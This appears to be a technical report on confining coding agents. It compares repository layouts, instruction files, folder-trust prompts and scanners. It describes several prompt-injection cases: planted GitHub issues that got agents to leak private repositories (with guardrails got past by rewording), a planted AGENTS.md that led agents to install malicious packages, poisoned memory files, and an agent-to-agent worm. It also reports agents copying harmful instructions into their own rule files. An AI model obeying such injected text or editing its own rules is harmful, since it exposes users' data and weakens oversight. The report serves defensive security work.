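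A company with several repositories could merge them or give the agent a token that covers them all. Pine and de Halleux (2026) describe an agent that works across repositories for Aspire, a ten-person team that builds tools for distributed applications. When developers merge a change to the product, the agent drafts a pull request with the matching documentation change and asks an expert to review it. Over 30 days, the team merged all 82 of these pull requests, with a median time of 44.8 hours.

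These are the vendor's own figures, published on GitHub's blog. They show the arrangement is useful to one team, but they include no comparison with an agent confined to one repository. The team also limited the agent's permissions and had it create only drafts, so its experience does not support giving agents unrestricted tokens.

Research on code completion gives some support to the idea that models benefit from seeing more code. *CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang et al., 2023) found that models completed code more accurately when the prompt included relevant material from other files. But the study used much older models, and the other files came from the same repository. Measuring the gain from access to several repositories would require giving the same agents the same cross-project tasks with and without that access.

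As a compromise, GitHub's polyrepo guidance suggests that one program find the affected repositories and open an issue in each. A separate run then makes the change in each repository, with permissions for that repository alone. Another repository lists the exact version of every component, and its pipeline tests them together. This keeps each agent session narrow, but it requires more coordination, and somebody has to keep the list current.

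### Two disclosures of private repositories

Two public demonstrations show how a token that spans repositories can undo the separation between them. In both, researchers used a public issue to make an agent disclose private content. This section focuses on the access the agent had, not on how the issue's text influenced it.

#### The GitHub MCP server, May 2025

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) used a test account with a public repository and several private ones. Claude Desktop had access to all of them through GitHub's official MCP server. Anyone on GitHub could open an issue in the public repository, and the researchers planted instructions in one such issue.

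When the user asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues, the agent read the planted text, retrieved private data and published it in a pull request on the public repository. The data included the name of a private project, the user's plans to move abroad and the user's salary. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant noted that many users allow calls automatically and stop watching.

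Invariant argued that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing the server alone, because the server's code was not at fault. It recommended giving agents access only to the repositories they need and limiting each session to one repository. Invariant sells software that enforces such rules, but the advice does not depend on its product. A one-repository rule would have stopped this disclosure, but it would also stop an agent from updating the logger and the payment service in the same session.

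In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that it would scan the MCP server's traffic with public repositories for secrets, and presented this as a defence against prompt injection. The protection is on by default for these repositories, according to GitHub's documentation. It scans for tokens, keys and other credentials, so it could stop an agent from publishing a password, but it is not designed to detect salaries or ordinary source code.

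#### GitLost, July 2026

The second case involved GitHub Agentic Workflows, which let teams write instructions in plain language for an agent to carry out in a pipeline. GitHub first made the feature available in February 2026, according to SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*. In July, the security company Noma disclosed a weakness that it called GitLost. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) gives the conditions:

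- The workflow started when an issue in a public repository was assigned, and the agent read the issue's title and text.
- The agent had read access to the organization's other repositories, including private ones.
- The agent could reply with a public comment.

Noma's researchers wrote an issue that resembled a request from a sales executive. The agent replied with the contents of a README file from a private repository. GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers varied the wording until one version got through. The repositories named in Noma's post, *GitLost*, belonged to a Noma account, so the demonstration did not expose a customer's code.

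SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* describes GitLost as a security defect in GitHub Agentic Workflows, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes it to a misconfigured workflow. GitHub's documentation supports parts of both accounts. By default, an agent workflow can read only its own repository and public ones, and a team has to supply another credential to let the agent read other private repositories. Once the team does, though, the setting that limits which repositories the agent may use defaults to everything the credential covers.

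GitHub also filters what the agent reads. According to GitHub's FAQ, an agent in a public repository sees only content from owners, members and collaborators by default. GitHub tells teams to turn the filter off for workflows that sort incoming issues, since they need to read what everyone writes. A team could therefore follow the documentation for two reasonable purposes, sorting public issues and consulting private code, and end up with an agent that reads both private code and text from anyone, which is dangerous.

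GitHub seems to have recognized the danger before Noma's disclosure. An earlier version of its documentation described an automatic lockdown meant to keep workflows in public repositories from reading private ones, but Noma's workflow could still read a private repository.

Accounts of GitHub's response differ, probably because they were written at different times. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not answered questions from The Register, a technology news site, and had not added Noma's proposed warning about sharing keys between repositories. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* reported that GitHub updated its documentation afterwards but Noma considered the underlying design flaw unresolved.

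On 12 July, GitHub merged a change that lets teams turn off protections against moving private data to public places. In the product's strict mode, teams cannot turn these protections off entirely, but they can exempt individual MCP servers. GitHub's description of the change does not mention GitLost, so the change may not have been a response to Noma.

Noma recommended giving agents minimal permissions, limiting what they can post publicly, and treating all text from users as untrusted. For the company, the most dependable of these measures is to withhold access to private repositories from any agent that handles public issues. GitHub enforces that limit when it checks the token, so it holds even if the agent follows a stranger's instructions.

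#### The common weakness

According to GitHub's documentation, Agentic Workflows read GitHub through the GitHub MCP server by default. MCP Directory's *GitLost* identifies an MCP server as the component that leaked the data. Both demonstrations therefore involved an MCP server as well as public issues, and in both the agent used access that somebody had given it.

GitHub kept outsiders from opening the private repositories themselves, so Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted by InfoQ, goes too far in saying that "the private repo was never a security boundary." But an outsider could get the agent to read the repositories and publish their contents, much as Bob relies on Alice in Miller's example.

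### The two layouts compared by type of failure

On GitHub, a polyrepo gives the company a better basis for confining agents because it can limit what they read, and most of its other limits apply without extra configuration. The second premise holds in a polyrepo only if the company divides its tokens, shared workflows and secrets along the same boundaries as its repositories. In a monorepo, the company can control merging well and separate deployment secrets, but an agent that can read one project can read every project.

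| Failure | Monorepo on GitHub | Polyrepo on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| The agent discloses private code | Any project in the repository may leak. | Only repositories covered by the agent's credentials may leak. |
| The agent edits a project it should leave alone | It can push the edit to an unprotected branch. Code owners can block the merge. | It cannot push without write access to that repository. |
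| The agent breaks shared code | Dependents may receive the fault at once, but one pull request can test them all. | Dependents can stay on an older version, but their tests usually run separately. |
| A bad change gets into a pipeline | It may affect any project, because one repository holds all the workflows. | It affects one repository, unless others use the same workflow. |
| A pipeline misuses a secret | Any workflow can request a repository secret. Separate environments can limit this. | Secrets are separate unless the organization shares them or one token deploys several projects. |
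| A public issue misleads the agent | A private monorepo has no public issues or comments, but outside text can arrive in other ways. | An agent with access to public and private repositories can carry data from one to the other. |
| An attacker steals a developer's credentials | The attacker can copy every project. | The attacker can copy every repository the developer can read, which may be all of them. |

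## Configuration and instruction files that act beyond their directory

The third premise is that files inside the boundary do not affect anything outside it. Suppose the company has moved its four projects into separate repositories and given the agent a token for only the documentation site. The agent can still edit every file in that repository, and some of those files take effect on developers' laptops and in later agent sessions.

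A developer who works on payment code might open the documentation repository to correct a page about refunds. If their editor or coding agent runs commands from the repository's settings, those commands run with the developer's permissions and can reach the payment code, even if the person who wrote the settings has no access to it.

### Files sorted by what they control

Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, divide the material that coding agents rely on into what executes commands, what instructs the agent, what connects it to tools and services, and what extends the editor. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, separate configuration files, which can set an agent's permissions and MCP servers, from rules and guidance files, which affect how it behaves. To test the third premise,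 the company also needs to know what acts on each file and with whose permissions:

| Kind of file | What acts on it | When | With whose permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | The compiler, the tests and the finished program | When someone builds, tests or uses the software | Those of the person, pipeline or service that runs it |
| Build and pipeline configuration | The build tool, the package installer and the CI pipeline | When someone installs or builds the project, or proposes or merges a change | The developer's on a laptop, the pipeline's on a server |
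| Editor settings | The code editor | When a developer opens the project, starts the debugger or rebuilds the development container | The developer's |
| Agent permission settings | The harness | When a session starts and around the agent's actions | Those of the person who started the agent |
| Instruction files | The model, once the harness has added them to the prompt | When a session starts, or when the agent reads a directory | Those the harness gives the agent |

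The harness enforces permission settings, but instructions in a file, including harmful ones, take effect only if the model follows them. Harmful instructions can do no more damage than the agent's existing permissions allow.

Settings files can contain commands as well as permissions. In Claude Code, a project's settings can define hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points in a session. Teams use them, for instance, to format code after each edit or to block changes to production files. Barbaste and colleagues compared April and July 2026 versions of the same harnesses and found that rules about agents' behaviour had been moving from prompt text into configuration. Codex had adopted Claude Code's hook names unchanged.

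### How harnesses find and combine instruction files

An instruction file can apply to one user, one project, one directory or a whole organization. Codex combines them as follows, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*:

1. It loads the user's own file, which applies to every repository that person works on.
2. It searches upwards from the working directory to the project's root, which by default is the directory that contains Git's data folder.
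3. It joins the files it finds, starting at the root and ending with the working directory.
4. It stops adding files when their combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default.

A file nearer the working directory overrides an earlier one only because it comes later in the prompt. Both rules are still in the prompt, so the model has to resolve any conflict between them. Because Codex starts at the root, a very long root file can also use up the size limit and leave no room for the payment directory's own rules.

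According to *Claude Code Memory*, a set of notes on the product, Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md files from the working directory up to the root of the file system, so a file in a folder above the repository also applies. It loads CLAUDE.md files from subdirectories only when the agent reads something there. Since September 2026, it has also read AGENTS.md in projects that have no CLAUDE.md.

These rules give a file several ways to shape work outside its own directory:

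- A file at the root of a monorepo applies to every project in it. If an agent edits the file to suit the documentation site, agents working on the dashboard load the same text.
- A directory's file can join a session that concerns another directory. Suppose a developer starts Claude Code at the root of a monorepo to fix a refund bug, and the agent consults the documentation pages on refunds. The documentation directory's instructions then join the prompt, and they are still there when the agent edits the payment code.
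- An instruction file can import text from other files. An edit to the imported file changes the agent's instructions even though CLAUDE.md itself stays the same.
- The user's own file applies to every project on that laptop, whichever layout the company has chosen.

Separate repositories remove the shared root file and the neighbouring directories, but the user's own file still applies, and people can still copy instructions between projects.

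### What instruction files contain

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 recently active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars each for an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the root. In October 2026, 6,006 of them (26.3%) had at least one. The share rose to 59.6% among the 89 repositories with the most stars, and it ranged from 13.0% of projects in C to 40.8% of those in TypeScript. Of the 2,388 repositories with both files, 1,540 had a CLAUDE.md that only referred to AGENTS.md. A company that required review only for changes to CLAUDE.md would therefore often miss changes to the instructions in AGENTS.md.

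The median project had 818 words of instructions, and 98.2% of projects had at least one rule. Rules about building, environments and delivery appeared in 72.6% of them, and rules about the agent's workflow and conduct in 67.3%. These two figures are rough because the language models that sorted the statements by subject matched the human reviewer's subject area only 43% to 50% of the time in a check of 60 statements.

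Some of the text came from outside the project. In 93 repositories, a framework or tool had written its own block into the instruction file. In 44 of these, the block came from the development server of Next.js, a popular web framework, and warned models that the framework's interfaces might differ from their training data. Separately, 3.4% of projects, some of them among the 93, shared at least one paragraph word for word with the files of two or more other owners. If the company's documentation site used a framework that writes to the instruction file, an outside developer could change what the company's agents read there without opening a pull request. The Next.js warning is benign and probably useful, but the company would have to look at the file to know that.

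The census covers public repositories and leaves out nested files, so it cannot show how often directories in private monorepos have their own instruction files. The loading rules matter most in those monorepos.

#### Mistakes in instruction files

dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, drew up a list of six common mistakes from 14 articles by practitioners and companies. They then looked for the mistakes in 100 instruction files from popular repositories, collected in January 2026. They used fixed thresholds for two of the mistakes. For the other four, a language model flagged possible cases and one of the researchers checked them.

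| Mistake | Files flagged | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats style rules that automated tools already enforce | 62 | 58 |
| Has 200 lines or more | 42 | Fixed threshold |
| Includes instructions that only rare tasks need | 35 | 29 |
| Contains rules that contradict each other | 28 | 16 |
| Has not changed since its creation | 24 | Fixed threshold |
| Refers to another document without explaining why | 16 | 14 |

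The study found at least one mistake in 91 of the 100 files, but that count seems to include false alarms, so the true figure may be somewhat lower. Most of the mistakes concern length and clarity. They may waste money or distract the agent, but the study did not measure either effect. It deliberately left out secret keys in instruction files because that problem is not specific to agents.

The contradictions matter most for confinement. Dos Santos and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation, which warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting rules. One project in their sample gave two different directories for new components. If the company's root file told agents to leave the currency formatter alone while the dashboard's file told them to keep it up to date, the company could not count on agents following the stricter rule.

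The researchers also collected 383 pull requests that had changed these files, hoping to find discussions of further mistakes. Only 17 contained any substantive discussion of the files. This gives little reason to assume that people review instruction files thoroughly, though some reviewers may have read the changes carefully and approved them without comment.

### Asking whether a folder is trusted

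When a user opens an unfamiliar project, a harness can prompt them once to decide whether to trust the folder before loading its settings. A stranger's project should have no effect until the user agrees.

In *Caught in the Hook* (2026), Donenfeld and Vanunu of the security company Check Point describe three flaws in how Claude Code implemented this boundary.

- *Hooks.* The trust question suggested that Claude Code would run files only with the user's permission. Once the user had agreed to trust the folder, it ran the project's hooks without asking about them.
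- *MCP servers.* A project's settings could approve the project's own MCP servers. Claude Code then ran the servers' start-up commands before the user had answered the trust question.
- *API key.* A project's settings could redirect Claude Code's traffic to another server, also before the user had answered. The traffic included the user's API key, a token for Anthropic's service.

An attacker could have used either the hooks flaw or the MCP server flaw to run commands on a developer's machine. The stolen key could have affected more people, because it gave access to files a whole team stored in a shared workspace on Anthropic's service. Donenfeld and Vanunu demonstrated these effects on their own systems and reported no victims.

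Anthropic fixed all three before Check Point published the details in February 2026. It made the warning more explicit in August 2025, stopped MCP servers from starting without approval in September, and in December delayed all network requests until the user agreed to trust the folder.

These fixes make the prompt clearer and ensure that it appears first, but they do not limit what the project's settings can do once the user says yes. A single answer also covers everything in the folder. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security firm Adversa showed in May 2026 that a malicious repository could run code after one click in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI.

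Asking developers whether they trust a repository also gives little protection inside a company, because they have good reason to trust their employer's documentation repository and probably said yes long ago. Donenfeld and Vanunu note that one compromised account could add harmful settings to an internal repository, and that reviewers rarely examine configuration as closely as code. An agent with write access could also add such settings, by mistake or after a prompt injection.

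#### An instruction file in a downloads folder

A folder's contents can also change after the user has trusted it. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an AGENTS.md file the firm found in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but a coding agent working in that folder followed its instructions and tried to install a known malicious package. Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran.

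The boundary between the user's instructions and material from the web failed. Websites can save files to the Downloads folder, yet the agent treated this file as though the user had put it there. Forever could not determine how the file had reached the machine. When Forever repeated the attack in an isolated environment, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts, according to VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026). Forever also reproduced the attack on Claude Code.

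The package is no longer on the npm registry, but Forever says the attack method still works and that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents worked as designed. Forever also reports that about half of its customers run agents in their Downloads folders. The firm sells protection against such attacks, and its customers may not be typical.

Which folders a harness takes instructions from is a design choice, so "nothing to patch" is also too strong. claude.nagdy.me, a third-party guide, lists a Claude Code setting that limits project instructions to those the organization manages. A company could use it to keep planted files out, but its agents would also ignore every useful AGENTS.md in its own repositories. Starting agents only in project folders would be less disruptive.

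### Protected paths

A harness can also stop an agent from changing certain files in a folder that it may otherwise edit. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a built-in profile for Codex that lets commands write to the project folder but keeps two of its subfolders read-only:

- .codex, which holds the project's Codex settings
- .git, which holds the repository's history along with settings and scripts that Git itself may run.

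Without this protection, an agent could change its own limits for the next session, or leave a script that Git would run with the developer's permissions.

The rest of the folder stays writable, including most of the files in the classification above. AGENTS.md normally sits at the project root, outside both protected folders, as do pipeline definitions, package scripts and editor settings. Users can protect more paths, and one of OpenAI's examples protects the development container's settings. OpenAI advises treating writes to scripts, build steps and similar files as sensitive, because another program may later run them outside the sandbox.

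A user can also override the protection, which covers only the local commands that Codex runs in its sandbox. It does not stop a colleague, or another agent with different settings, from committing a change to the .codex folder, which other developers then receive when they update their copies of the repository.

The company could use the code-owner rules described earlier to require approval for changes to all these files. This would protect the main branch, and therefore most colleagues. But a harness reads its settings and instructions from the working folder, so an unreviewed edit can take effect in the next session on the same machine.

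### Scanning context files

Scanners can look for harmful text in instruction and settings files before an agent loads them. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra say ordinary antivirus tools are poorly suited to this because the files are valid text or configuration with no malicious program inside. They describe an agent instruction file, designed to steal credentials, that had been available for almost two months without a single detection, and a harmful editor settings file that went undetected for several days.

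Their solution is a language model that reads the file and describes what the file would cause an agent or editor to do. They both work at Google, which sells this service, and their article gives examples of successful detections but no error rate. They also recommend that organizations define which agent-related files a repository may contain and require automated review before merging them. A company could do this without Google's product.

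A simpler method is to keep a record of approved files and examine only those that are new or changed. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) describes such a scanner for the small company's 43 repositories. In a test, the scanner caught all ten harmful files and wrongly flagged 3 of the company's 116 real ones. But Workloft wrote the harmful files itself, so the test is weak evidence that the scanner would catch instructions an attacker worded differently.

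NVIDIA similarly advises companies to protect the integrity of AGENTS.md and watch for unexpected modifications. This works best if the files rarely change, because someone has to decide which changes were expected. In Zarzycki's census they changed often, with 106,279 commits across the 6,006 repositories that had them, or roughly 18 per repository.

A more basic problem for scanners is that harmful instructions can be plausible. "Run the setup script before starting" is normal in an instruction file, but whether it is safe depends on the script, which a scanner that reads only AGENTS.md doesn't examine.

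### Administrator settings that a project cannot override

The controls described so far depend partly on individual users. An organization can instead set limits that neither the user nor the project can relax.

In Codex, administrators can define permission profiles and list the ones that users may select. Codex refuses any profile that is not on the list, including built-in ones that OpenAI adds in later versions. If a user's configuration conflicts with a requirement, Codex falls back to a permitted value and notifies the user, according to *The Codex CLI Instruction Stack* (Vaughan, 2026). Administrators can distribute these requirements through the cloud, through device management software, or as a file on each machine, and the cloud version takes priority.

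This is the strongest of the published protections against a project that tries to widen an agent's permissions. An agent on the documentation site could rewrite every file in the repository and still not unlock a profile that the administrator has excluded. There are three gaps:

- The requirements apply to one harness. They do not control what the code editor, the build tool or the CI pipeline does with files from the same repository, and a company that uses several coding agents has to configure each one.
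- They limit actions but not the instructions behind them. If the profile lets the agent edit the dashboard, a misleading instruction file can still lead it to edit the dashboard badly.
- Somebody has to choose the limits, and a profile broad enough for every team may be much too broad for the documentation site.

### Whether agents should edit the files that govern agents

Many projects let agents edit instruction files or agent settings, and there are good reasons to do so, though forbidding such edits would be the simplest rule.

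Instruction files need regular upkeep. Anthropic suggests adding to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when a code review catches something Claude should have known about the project. An agent that has just been corrected has the mistake, the fix and the relevant code in its prompt, so it can draft the new line in seconds. Yet 24 of the 100 files that dos Santos and colleagues examined had never changed, although all of the projects had remained active. An outdated file can misdirect agents, for instance by naming a test command that no longer works.

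Agents already make many of the changes to instruction files. In Zarzycki's census, 24.5% of the commits that touched these files carried a coding agent's mark, and 41.7% of projects had at least one such commit. The marks do not show which lines the agent wrote. Many tools leave no mark, so agents' true share could be higher.

Zarzycki's review of controlled studies, most of them preprints, found that instruction files had mixed effects on agents' success and cost. This slightly weakens the productivity case, but a team that keeps an instruction file presumably still wants it to be accurate.

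A mistake in an instruction file can affect every later session that loads the file, including those of developers with much wider permissions, whereas a mistake in the style sheet spoils some pages until someone fixes it. In the dependency graph of the company's 13 components, the card vault was the only one the documentation agent could not reach. If the company keeps all four projects in a monorepo, the documentation agent is allowed to edit the root AGENTS.md, and a payment developer starts using an agent on the vault, then that file connects the documentation agent to the vault, even though no code does. The strength of that connection depends on whether the payment developer's agent follows the text and whether anyone checks its work, but a safe estimate of reach has to include it.

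Prompt injection makes this worse, because an attacker who misleads an agent once could get it to save the instruction for later. The file that Forever found was meant to make the agent rewrite its own configuration.

The two kinds of file need different rules. An agent should not be able to edit its own permission settings, hooks or list of MCP servers, because it could then change its own limits, and the time saved would not justify that. Administrators can enforce this with protected paths and central requirements.

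For instruction files, a reasonable compromise is to let the agent propose changes to its current project's file in a separate pull request that a person has to approve. The pull request should be separate because a new line in AGENTS.md is easy to miss among forty edited source files. Only people should edit files that apply to several projects, such as a monorepo's root file or a developer's personal one. This arrangement depends on reviewers asking what a new instruction would do in other people's sessions, and the 17 discussions in 383 pull requests suggest that few do so now.

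Claude Code offers a partial alternative. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes CLAUDE.md files, which people write, from "auto memory", the notes Claude keeps based on users' corrections. This leaves the team's file under human control, but the notes also carry over into later sessions, and a reviewer who checks only CLAUDE.md will not see them.

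## Prompt injection that travels between repositories, sessions and agents

The fourth premise is that text the agent reads does not widen what the agent does. If the agent on the documentation site follows an instruction hidden in a customer complaint, a stranger gains some influence over everything the agent can reach. That influence can outlast the session, because the agent may copy the text into a file, its memory or a message to another agent.

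### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

The model receives the whole prompt, including everything the agent has read, as a single sequence of text. Harnesses label which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight, but nothing enforces this priority while the model runs. Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source.

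Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form and a vulnerable program runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from data.

Coding agents face an additional difficulty because much of their job is following instructions they find. A README explains how to build the project, and an error message may name the package to install. An agent that ignored all such text would be nearly useless, so agents have to judge which instructions serve the user's task.

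### The lethal trifecta

An agent that follows injected text does not necessarily disclose anything. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simple test of when it could. An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images an attacker could control
- a way to send data out.

The agent in the GitLost demonstration had all three. Taking away any one of them prevents this kind of theft, but the route out is hard to close completely. Any web request can carry data, even one that only loads an image, and so can a link the user clicks. In most of the cases Willison collected, vendors fixed the problem by closing a particular route. People who combine tools from several vendors have to close these routes themselves.

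The company could apply the test to its agents like this:

| Agent | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation agent with access to one public repository | Only its own token | Customer complaints | Public pull requests and comments |
| Dashboard agent with no internet access | Sales figures and private code | Text in installed packages | None, if the network block holds |
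| One agent that does both jobs | Sales figures and private code | Customer complaints | Public pull requests and comments |

The third agent is dangerous even though the company might consider both of its jobs low-stakes.

The test only covers disclosure. An attacker who wants an agent to delete files or write faulty code doesn't need access to private data or a way to send it out. The test also has to cover all the agents that share information as a group. If the documentation agent and the dashboard agent use the same memory, they may together have all three properties even if neither has all three alone.

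### Four channels

Injected text can outlast a session or leave a repository through at least four channels.

| Channel | Boundary crossed | Published countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Committed files | Between the person or agent that wrote the file and everyone who later opens or copies the repository | Review before merging, and checks on configuration and test files before an agent runs them |
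| Issues and error reports | Between outsiders and an agent that has a developer's permissions | Filters on who wrote the text, and screening of what tools return |
| Stored memory | Between one session and later ones | Review of changes to memory, and less authority for saved notes |
| Hand-offs between agents | Between one agent's prompt and another's | Sandboxes, and limits on which agents can write files or send messages |

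### Committed files

A committed file stays in the repository until somebody removes it, and every copy of the repository includes it. Code owners and protected paths can keep an agent from changing instruction files, but harmful material can also be in ordinary source code, tests or build settings.

Committed code can lead an agent to write vulnerable code even without an attacker. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested agents on identical tasks, varying only whether the existing code nearby was secure. It used 96 tasks in writing the server side of a web application and 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. In both settings, agents copied weaknesses from the existing code into their own. Prompts could reduce the effect but did not prevent it. When asked to review their work, the agents often recognized the weaknesses and attributed them to patterns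 in the existing code. Defences against prompt injection would not help, because the existing code contains no instruction to detect.

#### How the user's request changes the risk

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an unsuspecting user gives an agent a normal task in a repository that already contains malicious code. They took 20 real repositories and planted code that would send a file to an outside server. The server was a stand-in inside an isolated container, so no real data left the experiment.

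The attack's aim stayed the same throughout, while the researchers varied:

- the task, which was to install and build the project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature
- the wording, which was neutral, chatty and vague, very short, or careless and full of typing errors
- the extra instructions, which were absent, ordinary, or ordinary plus security rules
- the position of the malicious code, which was either in the file the task used or in a separate script that this file called.

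The three non-neutral wordings were based on 635 prompts posted on social media. Covering all the combinations took 1,920 runs, each with Codex and GPT-5.4.

| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user | Agent finished the task and the attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 34.9% |
| Install and build | 24.9% | 34.9% | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 36.7% |
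| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 44.7% |

The agent's task had the largest effect on risk. Running tests was about five times as dangerous as fixing a bug, and the agent seldom noticed anything wrong. Zhu and colleagues think that an agent inspects the configuration when setting up a project but treats test files as tools when running tests. The comparison between setup and testing is partly confounded, because the malicious code was in a configuration file for setup and in a test file for testing. However, the bug and feature tasks also used test files, so the location of the code cannot explain why they were safer than running tests.

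The wording of the request had a smaller effect. The attack succeeded in 20.5% of runs with very short requests and 25.8% with neutral ones. The paper gives two opposite explanations. One is that a vague request makes the agent explore more thoroughly and find the malicious code. The other comes from a case study in which the short request made the agent do less, with 37 tool calls instead of 52, so it never reached the malicious test. Short requests led to slightly fewer warnings and fewer finished tasks, which fits the second explanation better and means that terse requests are not a useful defence.

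Security rules raised the rate at which the agent warned the user to 14.8%, compared with 10.1% for ordinary instructions alone. The rules did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. Zhu and colleagues recommend that harnesses stop the agent when it raises an alert, and examine configuration and test files before running them.

The researchers also ran smaller comparisons without extra instructions. GPT-5.4 was much less vulnerable in OpenCode, an open-source harness, than in Codex (7.7% against 22.6%), and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 6.6%. But these differences are hard to interpret. The Claude Code results record no finished tasks in 610 runs, which suggests a problem with the runs or the scoring. An agent that gives up early may never reach the malicious code.

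Every agent in the study could act without asking permission, so the rates do not apply to more restricted modes. The attack was working code, not text meant to persuade the model, so a developer who ran the same tests by hand would have triggered it too. Asking an agent to "just run the tests" in an unfamiliar repository is therefore risky for the company, even though it changes no code.

### Issues and error reports

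Agents often read text from services that sit outside the repository. Three demonstrations from June and July 2026 show how varied these sources are:

- *Error reports.* Tenet Security planted instructions in Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software, according to Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*.
- *Project management.* Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, describes hidden text in Microsoft's platform for hosting code and tracking work. An agent that followed it would use the developer's own permissions.
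- *Set-up messages.* Mozilla's 0DIN team used a repository with no obviously malicious content. Claude Code ran into an error during set-up and followed the suggested fix, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*.

Some of the text in a company's error reports may come from whoever was using its software at the time. A company that filters public issues could easily overlook these reports, since its own software normally produces them.

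GitHub's filter on who wrote an issue is one countermeasure, though it only works for services that can identify the writer. Claude Code screens what its tools return. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a separate check looks for attempts to redirect the agent and adds a warning to the prompt if it finds one. The model still reads the suspicious text and has to heed the warning. Claude Code also has a reviewer model that can block the agent's actions.

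### Stored memory

If an instruction gets into the notes an agent keeps between sessions, it can affect later sessions that never see its original source.

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander et al., 2026) tested this in the workspace of a fictional software engineer. The workspace held a small code library, personal finance notes, and files of instructions for the agent. Some of these files loaded automatically, and the agent had to choose to open others. The researchers placed one of three harmful instructions in a file where it would look natural, then gave the agent an ordinary task. They ran each combination of model and instruction ten times, using Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex for the GPT models.

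| Model | Wrote code that reveals a private key | Installed a package version with known flaws | Recommended a particular credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The more capable models always refused to reveal the key but usually installed the flawed package, probably because the instruction looked like an ordinary project requirement. The columns are not directly comparable, since each instruction was in a different file. GPT-5.2's zero for the package is misleading because the model accepted the instruction as legitimate but did not carry it out. In one case it moved the instruction into AGENTS.md, where every later session would load it.

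#### What remained after three sessions

The researchers also tested whether the instruction was still in the files after the agent did three tasks in sequence: one that could trigger the instruction, an unrelated one, and another that could trigger it.

Opus 4.7 refused to reveal the key every time, but the instruction survived in all ten sequences. It told the user that the credit card instruction looked like an injection and asked whether to delete it. The user in the experiment never answered, so the text stayed in nine of ten cases. GPT-5.2 removed the key instruction in all ten sequences, and in at least one it wrote its own rule against revealing secrets.

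If the agent leaves the instruction in place, a later session with a weaker model may follow it. If the agent deletes it without asking, it is editing its own rules, and an attacker could try to exploit that habit. Blocking the session until a person decides would avoid both problems but would interrupt the work.

Writing harmful code once could also make the agent more likely to write it again. Haiku 4.5 wrote the key-revealing code in 60% of first tasks and 100% of later ones. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the second request seemed less suspicious because the project already contained a file with the same code. The instruction was now in effect stored in a committed file as well as in memory, so deleting the memory would not remove it.

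#### How harmful text gets into memory

The experiment started with the harmful text already in the agents' memory files. In exploratory attempts, the researchers could not reliably get an agent to copy such text into them from outside content. This supports the fourth premise and suggests that the models treat their memory files as more privileged than other text.

However, an injection could also get in when a user copies a popular configuration from a public repository without reading all of it. Gadgil and colleagues cite another route, demonstrated by Cisco, in which a malicious npm package changed Claude Code's memory and affected every project on the machine. Anthropic has closed that route.

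The study proposes that systems require review for changes to important memory files, check those files at the start of each session, and prevent saved facts from overriding safety rules. It did not test these measures. The last would help against an instruction to reveal a key, but it might not stop one that only names a package version, because that looks like a fact about the project.

### Hand-offs between agents

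An agent may pass injected text to another agent in a message, a file or a task description. The receiving agent may trust the text more because it came from a colleague's agent. If the text leads each agent to pass it on, it can spread like a computer worm.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested such a worm on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and connect to messaging services. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models, and it passed through as many as five agents in a row. Longer chains tended to fail when the models' rewording gradually weakened the text.

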